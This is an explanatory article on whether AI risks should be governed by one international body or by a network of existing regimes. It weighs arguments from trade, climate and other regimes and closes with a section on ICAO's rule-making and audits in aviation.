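# Whether AI risks should be governed by one international body or spread across existing ones

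## What it means to centralise or spread the governance of AI risks

The international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the treaties, standards, principles and organisations through which governments try to manage effects of AI that cross borders. No single organisation is in charge of it. Aviation, health, telecommunications and weapons each have their own international bodies or treaties. Most of these are older than modern AI, and many now deal with AI within their field. Since at least 2018, governments and scholars have also proposed organisations for AI itself, and some would have a single organisation cover AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

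The customers of Mistral AI, a French company, illustrate the difficulty. Mistral makes general-purpose models, meaning AI models usable for many tasks in many sectors. Airbus (2026) announced in May that it would explore running such models on board aircraft, for example to recognise objects automatically. Mistral's models also power Synapse, a tool that gives doctors recommendations for individual patients. Mistral AI's *Synapse Medicine* (2026) reports that 300 hospitals and more than 30% of French general practitioners use it. Helsing (2025), a defence company with strike drones in Ukraine, is developing models with Mistral, and Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports a three-year contract with the French armed forces. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is a better example for the biology laboratory. Anthropic's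 *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes how Claude designed protein binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target. Anthropic now runs biological experiments in its own laboratory and wants AI agents to work with the equipment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Built Its Reputation On AI Software* (2026).

Suppose a single AI model were used in a cockpit, a hospital, a drone and a laboratory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) could claim authority over its use in the cockpit, and the World Health Organization (WHO) over its use in the hospital. The drone would fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, and the laboratory would fall under the Biological Weapons Convention if its work were turned to hostile purposes. These claims all concern uses of the model, and it is much less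 clear who could claim authority over the model itself before it is installed anywhere.

### Regimes, regime complexes and degrees of centralisation

ICAO is part of an international regime, which is the set of rules, norms and decision procedures that states accept in one area, in this case civil aviation. It is also a specialised agency, a UN-linked organisation with its own treaty, members and budget for one field. WHO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) are also specialised agencies. A regime can exist without an agency. The CCW, for example, operates through a treaty and regular meetings of its parties.

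Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for several regimes that overlap on one issue, with none in charge of the others. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) sets the minimum at three regimes with overlapping members and potentially troublesome interactions. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman notes in a review essay, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), that scholars have since argued over whether the definition should require a lack of hierarchy. This matters in practice because, without that requirement, a regime complex might acquire a lead organisation and still count as a regime complex.

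Fragmentation means a patchwork of institutions on one issue that differ in scope, members and often rules. "Decentralisation" can describe the same arrangement but sounds more favourable. Centralisation means placing the coordination, oversight or regulation of an issue under one international body, and it is a matter of degree. Cihon and colleagues contrast trade, most of which is covered by the World Trade Organization (WTO), with the environment, where hundreds of agreements run side by side. Between these extremes, separate agencies might only exchange information, apply a lead body's common principles in their own fields, or hand over their AI work altogether. In *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, Geith measures such arrangements on four dimensions (scale, diversity, density and hierarchy), so two regime complexes of equal size can differ considerably in how centralised they are.

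AI governance is largely decentralised. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites a Council of Europe inventory of AI initiatives between 2015 and 2021, which lists 166 from international organisations and 154 from national authorities. A later count by Geith and co-workers, summarised in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), covers more than a hundred institutions, which are concentrated in Europe and often do much the same work. Even with so many institutions, participation is uneven. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven wealthy members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred other states had joined none.

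Centralisation is different from scope. Tallberg and colleagues call a regulation horizontal if it covers several policy areas and vertical if it covers one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, have each adopted horizontal AI principles, so broad rules can come from competing sources. Conversely, a central body could cover a narrow area. Cihon and colleagues suggest a few, including large-scale computing hardware and high-risk military applications.

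### Three possible homes

The many bodies that already exist could continue to govern AI. Tallberg and colleagues describe three ways the law can come to cover it. States can reinterpret existing law, for instance by applying the humanitarian-law principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution to autonomous weapons. They can amend it, as they did in 2015 when they changed the 1968 Vienna road traffic convention to accommodate automated vehicles. Or they can write new law, inside or outside an existing body.

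Supporters of spreading governance across several institutions want different things from it. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) consider the present regime complex weak and want to strengthen it by improving coordination between institutions and building their capacity. They argue that rivalry between states makes anything more ambitious unrealistic. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, are more enthusiastic. They favour a "network of networks" in which duplication is useful because one forum can fail without bringing down the rest. They base this partly on the internet and its multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers and civil society take part in rule-making alongside governments. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how users of shared water and fisheries govern themselves through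 many overlapping centres. That comparison is limited because fishers on one coast can watch each other's boats, whereas an AI company can train a model without its rivals or foreign governments seeing it. A spread-out system also permits forum shopping, which means choosing, leaving or creating a venue because it favours one's own position.

The alternative that has attracted the most public attention is a dedicated AI body, an international organisation that deals only with AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both called for one like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. A dedicated body need not be a safety regulator, however. In July 2025 China announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and Guey and colleagues find that its stated agenda focuses on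 development and access to AI. Both proposals would centralise AI governance, but they cover quite different functions.

An all-hazards institution would be responsible for several kinds of catastrophe, such as AI, biological and nuclear. It is usually meant to address global catastrophic risk, which is the risk of harm on a worldwide scale. One common threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity. One argument for combining the hazards is that they overlap. Kerry and colleagues point out that AI which predicts how proteins fold can help develop both drugs and bioweapons. An organisation for AI alone would have to share that problem with the biological regime. An all-hazards institution would handle both the AI and biological sides, but creating it would require negotiating a far larger mandate.

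### Functions that can move separately

Governance includes several kinds of work, and states could centralise one kind without the others. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions. Three are about producing and distributing technology: safety research, building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and widening access to it. The other five are building consensus on opportunities and risks, setting standards, helping states to implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power. The list has no separate entries for coordination between institutions and emergency response, which any system for managing risk also needs. Five functions are enough for comparing institutions that deal with risk.

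| Function | The work | A body that does it in another field or across fields |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Establishing what experts know and dispute about capabilities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Standard-setting | Writing technical and safety requirements | ICAO |
| Coordination | Keeping separate bodies from duplicating or contradicting each other | UN System Chief Executives Board |
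| Inspection and licensing | Checking compliance; granting or refusing permission | IAEA (inspection) |
| Emergency response | Raising the alarm and organising help once something has gone wrong | WHO |

These functions require very different things of governments. A scientific panel needs evidence and experts, and its findings do not bind states. An inspectorate needs access to companies and data centres that a government may regard as strategic assets. A government can therefore consistently support one worldwide panel and reject a worldwide inspectorate, and events have so far roughly followed that pattern. The UN's International Scientific Panel on AI met for the first time in July 2026, according to Chesterman. Ho and colleagues found little international activity on oversight and certification in 2023, and no worldwide body licenses AI models today. Standard-setting is active but spread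 across several organisations, and Kerry and colleagues cite a British catalogue of some 254 AI standards published or in preparation. There is almost no international provision for emergencies. The OECD has been developing systems for reporting AI incidents, but reporting an incident afterwards would not stop a dangerous model that had leaked online from spreading.

Ho and colleagues divide their eight functions among four model institutions. Two of these are a commission that would assess the science and a governance organisation that would set standards, support their implementation and possibly monitor compliance. They expect the commission to face politicisation and thin evidence, and the governance organisation to have difficulty persuading states to join and keeping up with the technology. They leave open whether new or existing bodies should take on these roles. The functions depend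 on each other to some extent. For example, an inspector needs a standard to inspect against, but another body could write it.

### One policy problem or many techniques

Much of the disagreement over where governance should sit comes from disagreement about what AI is. Sector regulators can see it as a technique like any other. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency is moving towards requirements specific to aviation. Such a regulator needs to decide whether an aircraft is safe, and a hospital's or an army's standard of proof would not help it do so. On this view, a central AI body would have to relearn aviation, medicine and much else. Chesterman sees a serious gap at the global level but partly agrees, saying that states can uphold safety requirements and norms against bias by ensuring that existing human rights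 and product liability law applies to AI.

The gap Chesterman describes concerns AI that people could neither control nor contain. The sector view handles this danger poorly because it would originate in the model and not in any one use of it. Kerry and colleagues quote the finding of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment convened by the British government, that developers understand little about how their general-purpose models operate. Outside firms can also retrain a model after its release. A hidden flaw in the model from the opening example would be present in the cockpit, the hospital, the drone and the laboratory at once, and each regulator would see only its own installation. The people able to correct it would work for the developer, and Chesterman stresses that frontier development is concentrated in a few firms in a few jurisdictions.

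Kerry and colleagues also start from AI's breadth but conclude that no one body could have the capacity to oversee something so general. They find the usual analogies inadequate because electricity was general-purpose but posed no immediate threat to national security, while nuclear energy posed that threat but was not general-purpose. The two camps differ mainly over where they think a given harm can be stopped. Whoever certifies an aircraft can deal with a misleading cockpit display, but a model that gives expert help with weapons to anyone who asks is better stopped before release. Existing agencies will therefore seem nearly sufficient to people who worry mostly about the first kind of harm, but not to those who worry mostly about the second.

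Some critics object that AI is too varied and too hard to define for any central body to have a workable mandate. Cihon and colleagues reply that "environment" and "energy" are just as hard to define, yet governments run ministries for both. This refutes the claim that a workable mandate is impossible, but it is weaker evidence that one is attainable between states, because a cabinet can settle a boundary dispute between two ministries and no one has that authority over international organisations.

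*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that commercial AI fits the picture of a regime complex, with overlapping standards bodies, laws and ethics boards. It argues that strategic AI development does not, because the relevant institutions are opposed security blocs that do not see themselves as governing a shared problem. If that is right, military and frontier AI might fall outside both a central body and a network. The line between commercial and strategic AI is not firm, however. In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fell out publicly over military use of Claude, the same general-purpose product that civilians use. Chesterman takes the dispute as a sign that the separate communities working on civilian, military and advanced AI may be starting to merge.

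### Four questions for every case

Institutions as unlike as ICAO and the CCW are hard to compare in the abstract. Four questions make it possible.

1. Does the body's mandate reach the developer of a general-purpose model? A rule for aircraft makers may never touch the company that trained the model. Even agreements specifically about digital technology tend to stop short of it. In the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, states committed themselves to bring their own legislation into line with international law, but merely "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

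2. Are the leading AI states members? That means the United States and China before anyone else. One estimate cited by Kerry and colleagues puts total AI investment at $763 billion for the United States and $97 billion for China, against $46 billion for France and Germany combined. A body without the first two might still write good rules, which would then not apply where companies build most of the frontier models.

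3. Can it bind states and check compliance? These are separate powers, and a treaty may bind its parties without providing a single inspector. Much AI governance so far is soft law: principles, guidance and voluntary standards that do not legally bind. There is usually a trade between breadth, how many states join an agreement, and depth, how much it demands of them. Soft law can be a beginning, and Chesterman notes that human rights norms deliberately started out broad and shallow. They also took much of the twentieth century to develop.

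4. How long did it take to produce a rule on AI? The fair starting point is the date on which the body took up the subject, and a voluntary rule counts, provided that nobody mistakes it for a binding one. The European Union's AI Act offers a yardstick from a regional body with real legislative power. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 and the EU adopted it in 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to work generative AI into the text in a hurry.

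## The arguments for and against a central body

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modeled on the UN panel that assesses climate science. The United States vetoed the plan at the G7 in 2019, and the negotiations moved to the OECD. The proposal became the Global Partnership on AI, which began in 2020 with fifteen members and had no power to bind them.

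In a 2020 paper, Cihon and colleagues drew six considerations for AI governance from the history of earlier international regimes, chiefly in trade and the environment. Two favour a central body, which would have more political power and would cost less to run and to attend. Two count against it, because it would be slow to set up and hard to change, and it would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. The last two, its effects on forum shopping and on policy coordination, would depend on its design. The historical evidence is much better for some of these considerations than for others.

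### Power and cost

A central body has political power when governments and other organisations cannot easily ignore it. The main example in Cihon and colleagues is the WTO. A member must give every other member the trade terms it gives to its most favoured partner, and this rule became the basis of world trade. The WTO also influenced environmental treaties. Their negotiators avoided trade measures because they were wary of conflicting with WTO rules, although nobody had ordered them to. A strong AI body might similarly influence what aviation or health agencies write about AI without having authority over them.

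That kind of influence has weakened environmental treaties, because negotiators avoided trade restrictions, which are among the few penalties such treaties can threaten. If the members of an AI body mainly wanted to speed up adoption, its rules could discourage safety measures elsewhere in the same way.

Environmental governance, by contrast, is spread across hundreds of agreements, none of which has to defer to the UN Environment Programme when they overlap. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in place of the refrigerants and other chemicals that were destroying it. HFCs spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, so one treaty promoted what governments were trying to limit under another. The parties resolved the conflict only with the Kigali Amendment of 2016 (Cihon and colleagues date it to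 2015), which takes many years to implement. A similar conflict could arise over AI if a development agency urged companies to publish the weights of their models, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that poorer countries could use them, while a security body urged the same companies to keep the weights secret.

The HFC case is weaker evidence for a central body than it first appears, because governments ended the conflict by amending the treaty that had caused it, without creating a world environment organisation. Still, the conflict lasted 29 years, which is a serious argument against fragmentation.

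Cihon and colleagues themselves raise the best objection to the argument from power. The United States expressly supported the WTO, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which may only have given American power an institutional form. The WTO's later history is consistent with that. *Governing in Complexity* (Schmidtke and Hofmann, 2026), which compares 15 case studies of global governance, finds that the WTO's influence weakened after the Doha Round of trade talks collapsed and its dispute settlement system stopped working properly. It remained the central trade body throughout. If so, an AI organisation would be about as strong as the leading AI states wanted it to be.

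A simpler argument for a central body is cost. Separate bodies need separate secretariats, reports and meetings, a problem that lawyers call "treaty congestion" in environmental policy. Cihon and colleagues saw the same problem in AI in 2020. Meetings on different continents overlapped, and each organisation had to hire its own machine learning specialists, who were scarce and expensive. Small charities and poor countries cannot send someone to every meeting, as a large technology company can, and the industry's experts are more likely to get the rules they want when its critics are absent.

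Weaker parties sometimes gain from a second venue, however. In the dispute over patents and medicines, low-income countries and civil society groups made little headway at the WTO and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), but they advanced norms on access to medicines through WHO and the Convention on Biological Diversity. Schmidtke and Hofmann find that extra venues generally widen access, as they did here, but that this case was unusual because influence tends to stay with those who have the staff to use every venue. A single organisation may not be open either, since roughly four in five international organisations work as relatively exclusive clubs. One body would almost certainly be cheaper to follow than ten, but whether the poorest countries had more say in it would depend on its voting rules.

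### Slowness, brittleness and depth

People who argue against central bodies most often cite figures from trade negotiations. In 1947, it took 19 countries eight months to agree on a tariff cut of 26%. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, it took 125 parties 91 months to agree on a cut of 38%. Climate negotiators took three years to write the Kyoto Protocol, which took another eight to enter into force.

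These numbers show that large negotiations are slow, but they don't quite show that central bodies are. Both tariff deals belong to the same trade regime. The Uruguay Round also dealt with services and intellectual property and created the WTO, so the additional months produced much more than twelve percentage points. A fragmented system that included 125 governments in every negotiation would have the same trouble. Fragmentation can, however, let a few governments go ahead without the rest.

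AI has two features that tend to delay agreement on how to govern new technologies. A few states have far more at stake than the others, and companies know much more than the governments that would regulate them. While governments negotiate, companies and leading states establish their own practices, which may be hard to reverse later.

A central body could also prove brittle, because an institution stable enough to be powerful may be unable to adapt when what it governs changes. The International Labour Organization struggled in the 1990s to reform how it made rules and who took part. A single body also gives lobbyists a single target, and Cihon and colleagues point to accusations that companies had undue influence over WHO during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. If a flagship AI organisation failed publicly, governments might reject better proposals afterwards. Maas, one of the paper's authors,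 later wrote LawAI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, which examines how institutions can govern AI with tools that AI may itself alter.

States can avoid some of this by writing expiry dates into a mandate, renegotiating it at intervals, or building the organisation in modules that they can replace one at a time. But a body that must renew its mandate every few years gives its largest members a regular opportunity to weaken it. Spreading governance across existing bodies does not eliminate lobbying, because a company with enough money can lobby in every forum, while its critics may only be able to afford one.

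The trade-off between broad membership and demanding obligations is harder to avoid through institutional design. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change expected the US Senate not to ratify a demanding treaty, so they settled on a system of national pledges with few legal obligations, which the president could join without the Senate. This weakened the agreement for every party, and the United States still left. Some scholars think the less inclusive Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate did more good. Led by the United States, it secured non-binding commitments from countries and companies that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

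The states with the most AI to regulate are also among the least willing to accept regulation. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a central body will probably have to choose between a wide membership and the power to enforce its rules. They see some promise in "critical mass" agreements, which a sufficient group of states adopts first and others can join later.

Decentralised bodies also have to choose between breadth and depth, and their AI agreements so far have mostly been broad and shallow. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) report in *Global AI governance* that all 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. By 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to implement its policy tools, and the others faced no consequences. The G20 countries all support the principle that AI should be fair, but applying it to facial recognition has involved bans in the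 EU, while China, citing social stability, permits systems that recognise ethnicity. The breadth-depth problem therefore counts against a central body only to the extent that such a body would force one level of commitment on everyone. An organisation with a common core and optional, stricter protocols might avoid this, but it would lose some of the coherence it was created to provide.

### Forum shopping and coordination

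A government that goes forum shopping can settle on one venue or work in several and play them off against each other. Most of the successful examples have been American. When developing countries wanted the UN's trade and development conference to handle intellectual property, wealthy countries pushed the subject towards WIPO and then into the WTO, over the developing countries' protests.

Forum shopping can also help those who are losing. When the issue of anti-personnel mines stalled in the CCW, campaigners and sympathetic governments took it elsewhere and obtained the Ottawa Treaty banning them. Opponents of autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. Whether one regards forum shopping as an abuse therefore depends partly on whether the issue should have stayed in the original forum.

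AI companies can also pick the forum they prefer. Leading firms sent representatives to the OECD's expert group on AI but did not seem to give the UN's forums the same priority. Roberts and colleagues add that four organisations write overlapping technical standards for AI, so a company can choose the one that suits it.

Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body might deter this behaviour. It would need to offer members something they could not get outside it. The WTO, for example, offers access to other countries' markets under predictable rules. It is much less obvious what an AI organisation could offer the United States, which already has most of the leading developers and the investment. Without such an incentive, a central body might only reduce the choices of states too weak to leave.

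Supporters of a central body argue that it would give everyone the same place to settle conflicts and reduce the number of contradictory mandates. Opponents argue that separate organisations often coordinate without anyone in charge. Secretariats talk to each other, and governments that belong to several organisations can carry requests between them. For example, parties to the UN climate convention have asked other organisations to cut emissions in their own fields. Supporters of "polycentric" governance, the many-centred kind that Ostrom studied, see an advantage in having separate bodies, because they can try different policies at different scales and copy whatever works.

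Trade is again the best example of how this happens and how long it takes. The 1947 tariff agreement and numerous regional, bilateral and sectoral treaties eventually came together in the WTO, but not until 1995. Cihon and colleagues also doubt that a "market" of AI institutions would be competitive, because computing power, expertise and political influence are concentrated, so a few large states can decide which institutions thrive. They add that a rule on computing power or data would affect nearly every use of AI at once, and agencies that each governed a single use would struggle to agree on such a rule by exchanging letters.

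### The fear of locking in a bad body

Cihon and colleagues say that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They do not recommend a particular organisation.

The argument is that a weak central body would be harder to correct than a scattered set of institutions, which governments can still merge, reform or bypass. Governments that wanted to do nothing could point to the central body as evidence that they were already acting, and anyone proposing something better would first have to explain why it was insufficient. Later agreements also copy early designs. The Montreal Protocol took its approach of targets and timetables from an earlier convention on air pollution, the Kyoto Protocol took it from Montreal, and most countries still frame their pledges under the Paris Agreement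 that way. A poor design for governing today's AI could similarly shape how governments handle much more capable systems.

Another argument against centralisation is that it might solve the wrong problem. If the real obstacle is rivalry between states, a new organisation would use up scarce political attention and take discussions away from experienced bodies without resolving the rivals' disagreements.

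This argument for patience is strong only if waiting does little harm. The HFC conflict and the slow formation of the WTO show that fragmentation can also last for decades, which makes it a kind of lock-in too. *Fragmentation and the Future*, a longer journal article by the same authors, applies the six considerations to high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Rapid progress towards such machines supports both sides of the argument. An organisation designed now might soon have the wrong mandate, but a network that takes forty years to organise itself would be far too late. There is reason to accept a flawed central body if the greatest dangers are expected soon and states are likely to grant it real powers, and reason to wait otherwise.

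### Three defences of a distributed system

Roberts and colleagues start from politics and distinguish two layers of difficulty. The first is that no government stands above states, so each state must worry about what the others intend and whether they will keep their word. AI makes this worse because governments see it as a source of economic and military advantage. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to slow China's progress, and a Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council in 2023 that these controls were undermining cooperation. The second is that international institutions have more members and face more complicated problems than when they were founded, with overlapping mandates and outdated procedures.

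Under these conditions, they argue, a body with the IAEA's powers is unrealistic. It would need unprecedented authority across many sectors, including access to private companies' work. They also argue that AI lacks the material bottlenecks that make nuclear technology controllable. This last point fits poorly with their description of the capacity to develop AI as highly concentrated, and with American export controls, which make sense only if advanced chips are a bottleneck. The political objection to a central regulator is therefore considerably stronger than the technical one.

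Roberts and colleagues want a stronger regime complex instead of a central body. Institutions would align their targets, share information, form partnerships and agree on ways to resolve conflicts. They treat new bodies as a second choice, because each one risks adding to fragmentation. In their view, the most urgent need is an expert body whose findings the other institutions accept. They would prefer a UN body for this role but doubt that one is viable, so they suggest the OECD as a stopgap. To make up for the OECD's mainly European membership, the G20 could assign it particular projects, as it has done with international tax.

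Supporters of spreading governance across several bodies admit that participants can shirk or break their promises, but they cite climate policy as evidence that the approach can still work. After the Copenhagen summit failed in 2009, governments relied less on a single global bargain and encouraged action by cities, companies and individual states, all informed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

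Schmidtke and Hofmann interpret both precedents differently. They class climate as a relatively hierarchical system because other initiatives align around the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement. Tax is their example of fragmentation, since the OECD and the UN run parallel frameworks with different members and priorities. If Schmidtke and Hofmann are right, climate policy succeeded partly because it had a centre, which AI lacks. The OECD's work on tax did not prevent a rival process from appearing. A strong regime complex of the kind Roberts and colleagues want might therefore need more centralisation than they suggest.

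Klein and Patrick (2024) wrote *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They regard a regime complex as the likely outcome and want governments to prepare for it. In March 2024, they said the search for a single institution had already faded.

Supporters of spreading governance across several bodies give three reasons why this suits AI. First, governments must make progress on several fronts at once, such as understanding the science, widening access and restricting military uses, and different bodies can specialise in each. Second, membership can vary by issue, with a universal body handling one and a small coalition another, and companies can be formal members where that helps. Third, work can begin without a treaty, which will be impossible to obtain in the near term for many AI issues.

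They also acknowledge the disadvantages. With no central body to coordinate them, the parts may contradict each other, leave gaps and make it hard to hold any government to account. Dissatisfied states can also create rival bodies. They cite cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers led to extreme fragmentation there. They recommend negotiating common principles at the start and including rivals where possible, and they praise Britain for inviting China to its AI Safety Summit in 2023. Including rivals has proved fragile, however. Kerry and colleagues note that China joined the declaration at that summit but not the one that followed in Seoul.

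Kerry and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, are the most optimistic of the three groups. They describe how ideas spread through their "network of networks". In 2016 Japan proposed that the G7 study AI. The G7 passed the task to the OECD, which in 2019 adopted ethical principles that the G20 then drew on. After ChatGPT appeared, Japan used its G7 presidency to begin the Hiroshima process. The G7 adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI before the end of 2023, building on promises companies had made to the White House. Another 49 governments now support the code, and the OECD has developed a system for companies to report how they follow it.

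This was extremely quick by the standards of international negotiation, and it reached the developers of general-purpose models directly, which aircraft or hospital rules seldom do. However, the code is voluntary, and China is not in the G7 or the OECD. The process also looks less distributed than the theory suggests, because almost everything passed through the same small group of wealthy countries and one secretariat in Paris. It is good evidence that a small group of like-minded countries can act fast, but weaker evidence about whether a large network can.

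### Whether redundancy makes the system resilient

The Brookings paper's most distinctive claim is that duplication protects the system. Cihon and colleagues make the related point that all the parts of a decentralised regime complex would have to fail together for it to fail as a central body can.

Having several institutions can provide a backup if one fails, much as a spare pump does. A backup helps only if it can do the same job, does not fail for the same reason as the first, and is actually put to use. International institutions sometimes meet these conditions. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 without adopting its AI recommendation, but it already supported the OECD's AI principles, so the gap mattered less than it might have. Trade is a more mixed case. When WTO talks stalled, governments negotiated new rules in regional and smaller-group agreements instead. But the rules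 diverged, the basis for enforcing them collectively weakened, and the new agreements did not replace the WTO as a place to enforce rules.

Schmidtke and Hofmann provide the broadest test, combining cases from trade, climate, health, migration and digital policy with existing research. They find that whether having many organisations works well depends on whether the system has a recognisable centre and whether the most powerful states agree. Both conditions held after the 2008 financial crisis, when the G20 set the direction, two specialised committees worked out the banking rules, and the response was fast and ambitious. Neither held in migration, where regional arrangements multiplied without forming a coherent system and two global compacts had little practical effect on national policy.

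Across these fields, having more organisations usually led to more and faster decisions, but less ambitious ones. In forestry, however, ambition rose as the system became more complex, and in trade in genetically modified organisms, regular contact between overlapping organisations produced an informal division of labour. A formal centre is therefore helpful but not always necessary.

Most of this evidence is qualitative and comes from a few well-studied fields. It covers decisions and compliance, but not whether the underlying problem improved. The two conditions are also hard to separate. Governments that agree on banking rules are more willing to let the G20 lead, so their agreement may have produced both the centre and the good results. Creating a centre for AI would not necessarily lead governments to agree.

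Still, AI resembles the unfavourable cases more than the favourable ones. It has no lead organisation, and Schmidtke and Hofmann write that in digital policy, a China-led coalition and US-aligned states promote conflicting rules. Such rivalry is a common cause of failure. If the United States and China will not accept inspection of their leading laboratories in one forum, adding more forums is unlikely to persuade them.

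The duplication is also where it is least needed. Kerry and colleagues cite a study that had identified 200 sets of AI ethics principles and frameworks by 2023. Losing any one of them would hardly matter. No international body yet inspects frontier developers or handles emergency response, so those jobs have no backup. Redundancy makes the discussion of AI resilient, but it does much less for the expensive or intrusive functions that matter most for catastrophic risks.

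### What mapping has found

Because Cihon and colleagues expected fragmentation to persist, they proposed monitoring whether the rules of different bodies conflict, whether the bodies are taking steps to complement each other, and whether they are filling gaps on their own initiative. They suggested doing this with expert surveys, analysis of the links between institutions, and software that could detect contradictions in official documents. The OECD's AI observatory or the UN's coordination board could then review the results regularly and help governments decide whether to centralise further.

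The most systematic mapping since then is *The AI governance regime complex* (2026), by the political scientist Johannes Geith. Geith built a dataset of international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024 and used it to map the regime complex on four dimensions: scale (how many institutions there are), diversity (how much they differ in kind), density (how closely they overlap or connect) and hierarchy (whether some have authority over others). Geith also compares AI with other international policy issues.

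Guey and colleagues report that Geith's work with Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg found the weak division of labour mentioned earlier. This counts against a distributed system, because Klein and Patrick's first reason for favouring one was that institutions could specialise, and after almost a decade of growth they had done so only slightly. The concentration in Europe also counts against it, since most frontier developers are in the United States and China. The system has clearly grown, though. Tallberg and colleagues report that in 2020 international organisations overtook national authorities as the main source of new AI governance initiatives.

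Guey and colleagues note that the dataset records how institutions relate to each other but not what they value, and that it ends before the newest bodies appeared. They coded fifteen bodies by values and found that Western-led clubs stress rights and safety, while China's initiatives stress sovereignty and development. Counting institutions and mapping the links between them also does not show whether they led a developer to test a model more carefully.

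Other researchers see the same spread of activity as a success. The Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) reports on regional forums that represent 62% of the world's economy. It finds that they take a practical, flexible approach to shared safety aims, adapted to local needs. However, forums that represent a large share of the economy may still require little of their members. CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that governance will increasingly take shape where people use AI, such as in banks, drug laboratories and hospitals. This is plausible for AI adoption, the article's subject, but it leaves out how to govern general-purpose models before anyone deploys them.

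Partial evidence exists on each of the three monitoring questions. On conflict, "fairness" has been applied to facial recognition in opposite ways, which shows that rules based on a shared principle can still be incompatible. On gap-filling, there has been more progress than a sceptic might have predicted in 2020. Within about a year of the British summit, several governments had set up institutes to test advanced models and linked them in an international network, though China was not part of it. The two gaps that Cihon and colleagues singled out, high-level machine intelligence and cyberwarfare that uses AI, are harder to fill this way because the leading states themselves would have to show restraint.

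Governments have declined to create even a modest central body for coordination. The UN's advisory body on AI proposed a new office to coordinate the organisations that write AI standards. The office would not have written standards or inspected companies itself. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, member states did not adopt the proposal and instead called on the standards organisations to collaborate.

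## AI in aviation and other transport

Civil aviation has had a central body, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), since the 1940s, and nearly every country is a member. If existing sector agencies can govern AI anywhere, they should be able to do it in aviation. But national authorities, not ICAO, license pilots, approve aircraft and fine airlines. ICAO's rules carry weight mainly because governments can refuse aircraft from countries that don't meet them.

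### How ICAO makes and enforces rules

The Chicago Convention of 1944 lets ICAO's Council, a group of states elected by the full membership, adopt standards and recommended practices as annexes to the treaty. ICAO now manages more than 12,000 of them in 19 annexes and says they usually take about two years to go from first proposal to adoption. The *Report of the Liaison Officer to the ICAO Air Navigation Commission* (2026), from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, describes the process. A panel of experts drafts a change. The Air Navigation Commission, a body of technical specialists, decides whether the draft is ready to send to governments and industry for comment, then reviews it again in light of their comments. The Council can then adopt the standard by a two-thirds majority, and it takes effect unless most member states object.

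A standard binds each state by default, but a state can opt out. Under Article 38 of the convention, a government whose rules differ from a standard must notify ICAO immediately, or within 60 days if the difference results from an amendment to the standard. This duty does not apply to recommended practices. According to ICAO, the main purpose of notification is to make everyone in aviation aware of national differences, and the convention sets no penalty for having one. ICAO gets both a wide membership and detailed rules by letting governments depart from standards as long as they report it.

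ICAO also audits its members. Its auditors examine the national authority, not the airlines, using a long, detailed list of "protocol questions" about the state's laws, inspectors and procedures. One question covers help for accident victims' families, and ICAO's *Draft Text for the Report on Agenda Item 24* (2025) records a Moroccan proposal to move it to another part of the audit. ICAO reports that its 2025 Assembly urged states to accept audits as scheduled, which suggests that some had been putting them off.

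The pressure to meet ICAO's standards comes mainly from other governments. Article 33 obliges states to recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and crews only where the issuing state meets ICAO's minimum standards. In early 2015, ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's aviation authority. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which kept Thai airlines from opening new routes there. Thailand replaced its aviation authority and re-certified its airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

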